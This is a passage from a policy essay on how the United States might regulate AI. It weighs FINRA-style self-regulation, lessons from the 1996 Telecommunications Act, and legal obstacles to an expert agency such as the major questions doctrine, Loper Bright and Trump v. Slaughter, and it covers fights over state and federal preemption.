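Support for copying FINRA grew quickly in 2026. Mark Thomas, who had proposed the idea in April, wrote in Lawfare that Google adopted it in June and Demis Hassabis in July. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has described a possible version in which technical organizations would write and update the tests, and accredited evaluators would apply them to frontier models before and after release. The FINRA model also has conservative critics. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the publication had called a year earlier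 for abolishing FINRA, which it considered an opaque private body with powers that belong to government. But the article concludes that the model may suit AI, which moves faster than federal rulemaking.

Graham Steele draws a less favorable lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026). He thinks self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Spiwak reported that some supporters of regulation had similar doubts about the DPA. The economist Hal Singer wanted a digital agency but thought it a mistake to let the tech industry develop the rules. The law professor Zephyr Teachout warned that companies would find a specialized agency easier to capture. Spiwak expected that future competitors would never get a seat on the Code Council and that the incumbents would take advantage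 of this.

His point is stronger for AI than for brokers or utilities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single company dominates it. Utilities mostly don't compete for the same customers, and regulators often let them recover the cost of a new standard through their rates. The few companies that build the most advanced AI models compete fiercely, and each could expect a large say in any code. Public members would need their own technical staff to resist these companies.

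The government's role raises a separate concern about independence. According to Fortune (2026), the FINRA-style body that the White House was reviewing before the accord would have come under the SEC, which the magazine described as the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee self-regulatory organizations. FERC's authority over NERC shows that Congress can give that role to other agencies. The administration drafted an executive order to create the body, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis argues for independent standards and auditing because he doesn't want the White House to control the regulator. Even a code council free of industry's influence could still answer to a president who favors some companies.

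### What does the 1996 Act show?

Levin thinks the FCC's expertise opened markets that incumbents would otherwise have kept closed. Thierer and Mark Jamison, who directs a utility research center at the University of Florida, think the Act worked best where it removed legal barriers and left companies alone. In the AEI volume, which Jamison edited, he argues against Hundt, not Levin.

Both critics concentrate on the rules that made the Baby Bells share their networks. In Jamison's volume, Thierer notes that three of the FCC's main orders on sharing ran to 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes, while the division between local and long-distance calls was becoming meaningless. Jamison adds that firms relying on the Bells' networks often grew quickly and then disappeared, because they could offer little different. These rules are the critics' best example, because Levin himself has doubts about the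 pricing.

The Act separated local from long-distance service and communications from computing just as digital technology was merging them. Jamison expects rules that sort AI by type of model, use or industry to become outdated in the same way, and he thinks an AI agency would keep industries from changing when they should. Outdated categories would be a problem for risk-based oversight, which has to categorize products before it can treat them differently. Levin answers that an agency can redraw the categories faster than Congress can.

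Thierer's evidence suggests that agencies seldom adapt when it means giving up power. In 1983 Congress put the burden of proof on anyone who opposed a new communications technology and gave the FCC a 12-month timetable. By Thierer's account, the agency mostly ignored the law. It did not repeal its rules for telegraphs and phone booths until 2025. He speaks well of a 2005 bill under which new FCC rules would have expired after five years. Congress could put the same limit on an AI agency's codes, which would be a better safeguard than the DPA proposal's promise of agility.

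The successes that critics credit to hands-off policy involved more regulation than they suggest. Jamison says the Act left mobile service largely unregulated, but the FCC capped how much spectrum one company could own and set rules for connecting mobile calls to the older network. Ruth Milkman, who had been Hundt's legal adviser, made this point at the AEI event in February 2026. Jamison also says that earlier FCC decisions, which made phone companies offer data services over open lines, created conditions for the web to flourish. He calls the effect unintentional, but it came from an access rule of the kind Levin favors.

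Hundt overstates the case in the other direction. He says mobile networks spread more slowly in Europe because governments there kept the price of calling a landline high to protect their state phone companies. But by 2000 Britain, Finland and several other European countries had more mobile subscriptions per person than the United States. Cheap connections may have helped in America, but they were not essential everywhere.

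The two sides also disagree about what counts as a success. Section 230, which Congress passed as part of the 1996 Act, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Thierer credits it with much of the growth of the American internet industry. Hundt thinks Congress should have repealed it or given the FCC power over the platforms' algorithms, because Section 230 let social media companies avoid responsibility for harm, including harm to children. Both effects could be real, so choosing between these views depends partly on how much harm a person would accept in exchange for the growth.

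John Mayo, a Georgetown economist who also contributed to Jamison's volume, suspects that consumers gained from the 1996 Act. But he says economists can't reliably work out what would have happened without it, because the internet and mobile phones were spreading at the same time. The Act is therefore better evidence about particular rules, such as network sharing, than about whether expert agencies work in general.

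### Where Levin and Thierer agree

Levin and Thierer disagree about creating a new regulator, but in the a16z conversation both said that the 1996 Act's national framework had worked on balance and that Congress should now act on AI. Neither expected Congress to act soon. Thierer said that lawmakers and their young staff faced too many complicated issues at once. Levin, who had testified twice the year before, said that hardly anyone at the hearings asked questions to learn something.

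Levin and Thierer would even dismantle the FCC in much the same way. Levin would move its spectrum work to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, and Thierer suggests the same move in his AEI chapter. Levin also said he used to go to meetings with the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a free-market think tank. He said the FCC seldom took the foundation's advice, but the meetings kept the agency from doing things that were "a lot stupider".

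Levin and Thierer also agree that national rules can be better than 50 sets of state rules. Levin would start with rules to protect children. Thierer would prefer Congress to override state AI laws comprehensively, and thinks it has the power to do so even if it wants to leave the field unregulated. Levin accepts that Congress has this power but objects to using it that way. In 1996 Congress replaced state rules with federal ones, and he sees little sense in overriding state rules when there are no federal ones to replace them.

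## Legal and political obstacles to an expert agency

In a September 2023 Brookings article, Levin and Wheeler warned that the Supreme Court could cripple a digital agency even if Congress created one. They supported the general direction of both Senate bills for such an agency but concluded that nobody knew whether its important decisions would survive in court.

### The major questions doctrine

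An expert agency needs a broad mandate, but such a mandate is risky under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and under President Obama the agency relied on that phrase to move electricity generation away from coal. The Court held that the phrase was too broad to support such a plan. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that Congress uses general terms so that an agency can respond to big new problems.

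Levin and Wheeler mainly object that the major questions doctrine is vague. Chief Justice John Roberts reserved it for "extraordinary cases", but Justice Neil Gorsuch would apply it to any matter that has great political significance, affects a large part of the economy, or requires billions of dollars in private spending. Many decisions about AI would meet Gorsuch's test. At the FCC, Levin and Wheeler often had to tell companies that precedent was against them, and the companies always answered that their case was extraordinary. Levin and Wheeler expected anyone who sued an AI agency to make the same argument, and thought a clearer standard might take decades.

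A law that describes the agency's powers vaguely could fail in court. Congress could list the powers precisely, but the Telecommunications Act of 1996 passed because it was ambiguous, and Levin and Tom Wheeler thought a precise AI bill might never get enough votes.

This dilemma is less severe than they suggest. The EPA was stretching a 1970 provision to cover a plan that the provision's drafters had not discussed. A new statute that named AI models and authorized binding safety standards for them would be much easier to defend. The risk would grow as the agency applied the statute to products Congress had not imagined, which is what Levin most wants an agency to do.

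Levin and Wheeler also predicted that the uncertainty would freeze some investment, especially in companies willing to meet higher standards. Levin has since rejected a broader version of this claim. In his 2026 podcast with the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, he said that investors don't hate uncertainty, because they trade on it every day, and that companies were putting trillions of dollars into data centers and other AI projects. Investment in AI as a whole did not freeze, though careful companies may have lost investment to careless ones. Levin and Wheeler give no evidence that this happened.

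They hoped, with some irony, that the doctrine was only a partisan excuse to strike down Democratic policies and might not be used against AI rules with support from both parties. That now looks less likely. In February 2026 the Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

Defenders of the major questions doctrine think it rightly leaves major policy decisions to Congress. Roberts presumed that Congress means to make those decisions itself, and voters who dislike them can vote against the legislators responsible. An article from the Cato Institute agrees that Congress should decide but argues that the doctrine does too little to make it do so. The Senate filibuster and other procedural hurdles usually stop Congress from responding when a court strikes down a rule, so the practical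 effect is less regulation. The article proposes a fast track for rules struck down under the doctrine. Simple majorities in both chambers could authorize such a rule, with limited debate and no amendments, and the president would still have to sign the resolution. For AI, this would give elected politicians the final decision without requiring them to foresee every issue when they write the original statute.

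Some conservatives would go further and bar Congress from delegating such decisions at all, however clearly it wrote the law. The Court has not struck down a statute on that constitutional ground since 1935. In 2025 it rejected such a challenge to the FCC's universal service program, which pays for E-Rate. Congress can therefore still delegate a good deal if it writes the law clearly.

### Using the government's buying power

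Levin and Wheeler's fallback avoids regulation. Federal, state and local governments would announce that they would buy AI only from companies that kept the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated in 2023. Governments would also bring large institutional buyers together to create a ratings agency, which would tell buyers whether a product met minimum standards and which products combined the best performance with protection for users and the public. These ratings could provide the market reward that Levin and Wheeler's 2024 proposal left vague.

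Under the plan, a government would choose its suppliers as a customer, so it wouldn't need the legal authority an agency needs to impose a rule on a whole industry. Levin and Wheeler expected governments to be the dominant buyers in defense, health care and education. A company that wanted those contracts might apply the same standards to all its products, since maintaining two versions of a model costs money.

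But purchasing standards don't bind a company that doesn't want government business. A developer of companion chatbots for teenagers could ignore them, and so could someone who releases a model for anyone to download. The standards also wouldn't compensate people harmed by a product. Ratings would help a hospital more than a parent, unless the agency published them in a form that parents could use. A new administration could also change the federal conditions without Congress. The fallback is a reasonable way to set standards for AI that governments use, but a poor way to protect children, which is one of Levin's main concerns.

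### The end of Chevron deference

The proposed agency's legal position got worse in June 2024, when the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of a statute when the statute itself didn't clearly settle the matter. Judges must now use their own independent judgment. Brookings' *As technology races forward, the ability to deal with it races in* (2024) objects that the change puts non-expert judges in the place of agencies that Congress created for their expertise.

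Levin and Wheeler helped to negotiate the 1996 Act, which left gaps for the FCC to fill. The FCC filled them knowing that courts would accept a reasonable interpretation. Under a similar AI law today, judges would decide for themselves what an unclear provision meant.

The FCC's net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, show the problem with *Chevron* deference. The agency adopted strict rules in 2015, repealed them under Trump and restored them in 2024, each time by reinterpreting the same statute. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, no longer bound by *Chevron*, struck down the restored rules. Companies now have a more stable interpretation of the statute, but the agency has lost some of its ability to correct course, the ability Levin values most.

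*Loper Bright* leaves Congress a way to preserve some flexibility. If a statute expressly lets an agency define a term, judges mainly check whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set. Congress could therefore write an AI law that expressly lets the agency decide what the duty of care requires of a developer. That provision would also help against a major questions challenge, though it might lose the bill votes.

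### The president's power to dismiss commissioners

In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute allowed a president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three.

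Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. In the majority's view, an agency exercises that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them in federal court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect the members of such commissions from dismissal without cause. The DPA would write rules and fine companies, so it almost certainly could not be an independent agency.

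The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. Congress might still be able to protect the members of a Code Council from dismissal, since they would only make recommendations, but the president could dismiss the commissioners who voted on those recommendations.

The case for the ruling rests on accountability. Voters elect the president, and if the president controls the regulators, voters know whom to blame for a bad rule. According to the Court's summary of the opinion, freedom from presidential oversight "does not deliver us to a promised land of technocratic governance" and often just makes officials more subservient to Congress. Levin's own history partly supports this, because the local phone companies used members of Congress to pressure the FCC over internet calls.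 Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, goes too far in saying that protected officials had no meaningful check on their power, since the Senate confirmed them, Congress controlled their budgets and courts reviewed their rules. Voters also cannot easily use a presidential election to judge one rule among thousands.

Levin said before the ruling that presidential control of the FCC would be "very bad for business". He feared that the agency would become another arm of the White House and debate only what was good for one person. He cited the FCC's approval of the merger of the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna as an example of political decision-making. In its order, the FCC found no risk that the merger would raise rates, then noted the company's promise not to raise them until late November 2026, just after the midterm elections. Brookings'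 *The Trump FCC’s regulatory guile* similarly describes the FCC as having turned from policy to politics.

After the *Slaughter* ruling, Levin told companies regulated by the FCC that they faced dangers other businesses did not and should help shape what came next (*The “Particular Dangers” of Slaughter’s Impact on the FCC*, Technology Policy Institute, 2026). In the same paper, he challenges the common view that the ruling settles that the president has total power over the FCC. Levin argues that the FCC's legal situation differs from the FTC's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Communications Act Could Give FCC Commissioners Firmer Legal Footing Than Slaughter* (2026).

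Reiter points out in *The Likely Weakened Role of "Independent Agencies" in a Post-Humphrey's Executor World* that the FCC's statute has never restricted the president's power to fire commissioners. So the successes Levin describes from the 1990s came from an agency whose commissioners had no statutory protection from removal. Presidents mostly left the agency alone, partly by custom and probably because they expected courts to apply *Humphrey's Executor* to it. An AI agency could work the same way under a president who chose not to interfere, but Congress can't require that restraint.

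Hundt thinks the loss of bipartisanship matters more than the loss of independence. He argues that when commissioners from both parties vote on a rule, they repeat on a small scale the bargaining that produced the law. As FCC chairman, he tried to make almost all decisions unanimous. Unanimity saved time, helped him with a Republican Congress, persuaded companies to go along and gave judges less reason to overturn the rules. He also had little choice, since by Levin's account the third Democrat on the commission, James Quello, was really a Republican.

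The Congressional Research Service suggests ways for Congress to restore some of this pressure. A statute could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. Such rules might stop a president from acting alone through the agency, but a few absences or dissents could then stop the agency from acting at all, which would be a serious drawback for a regulator that has to revise its rules quickly.

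### Who regulates in the meantime

In *Who Is Going to Regulate AI?*, Levin and Downes (2023) told business leaders to ask which government would lead, more than how or when it would regulate. The candidates were Congress, the European Commission, China, US states and the courts. Within the United States, the states have moved first. In June, ABC News (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* that they were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning not to. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that California and New York have laws on the most advanced models, and that Illinois has passed the first requirement for annual outside audits of large models.

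The federal executive branch also regulates AI, but without a statute written for it. Beier and MacCarthy complain that the administration used its export control powers as a "kill switch" in an episode involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. They want Congress to replace such improvised decisions with clear rules.

Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI with an executive order on December 11, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The order also directed the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to FedScoop.

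Levin had already told investors in August 2025 that the FCC could do little to curb state regulation of AI. In his reading of the case law, an agency that lacks authority to regulate something also lacks authority to preempt state rules on it, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Could Likely Do Little to Curb State Regulation of AI*. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr had pointed to two sections of the Communications Act, one that stops states from blocking telecommunications services and one that covers mobile service. Levin knew of no state AI law that blocked telecommunications services or addressed mobile service. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* reaches the same conclusion, and adds that under Trump's first FCC chairman the agency gave up authority even over broadband. The major questions doctrine would also help the states, since a decision to override their AI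 laws would surely count as a major question.

Levin later called Trump's attempt "clearly unconstitutional". That is too sweeping, because the order doesn't itself cancel any state law, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. Courts would have to judge each lawsuit and funding condition separately. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that federal law can override state laws requiring AI models to alter truthful outputs. The vote was two to zero on a commission with five seats. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, so the threat of litigation may have had some effect.

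Only Congress could settle the matter nationally, and by late November 2026 it had not. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, June 2026) described a plan by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding new obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave state protections for minors in place. In November, Trahan called for the federal rules to set a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. That version should have a better chance in the House after Democrats take control in January 2027, but Trump could veto it.

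Levin told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that he had no "unified theory" of what should be federal and what should be left to states. He thinks cybersecurity needs national standards, but on many other subjects he trusts local decisions more than he once did. He also blames the failure to pass a federal privacy law partly on Congress's inability to choose between setting a floor for state laws and setting a ceiling. With a floor, someone would have to decide whether each state law was more protective than the federal one, and without an expert agency that job would probably fall to judges.
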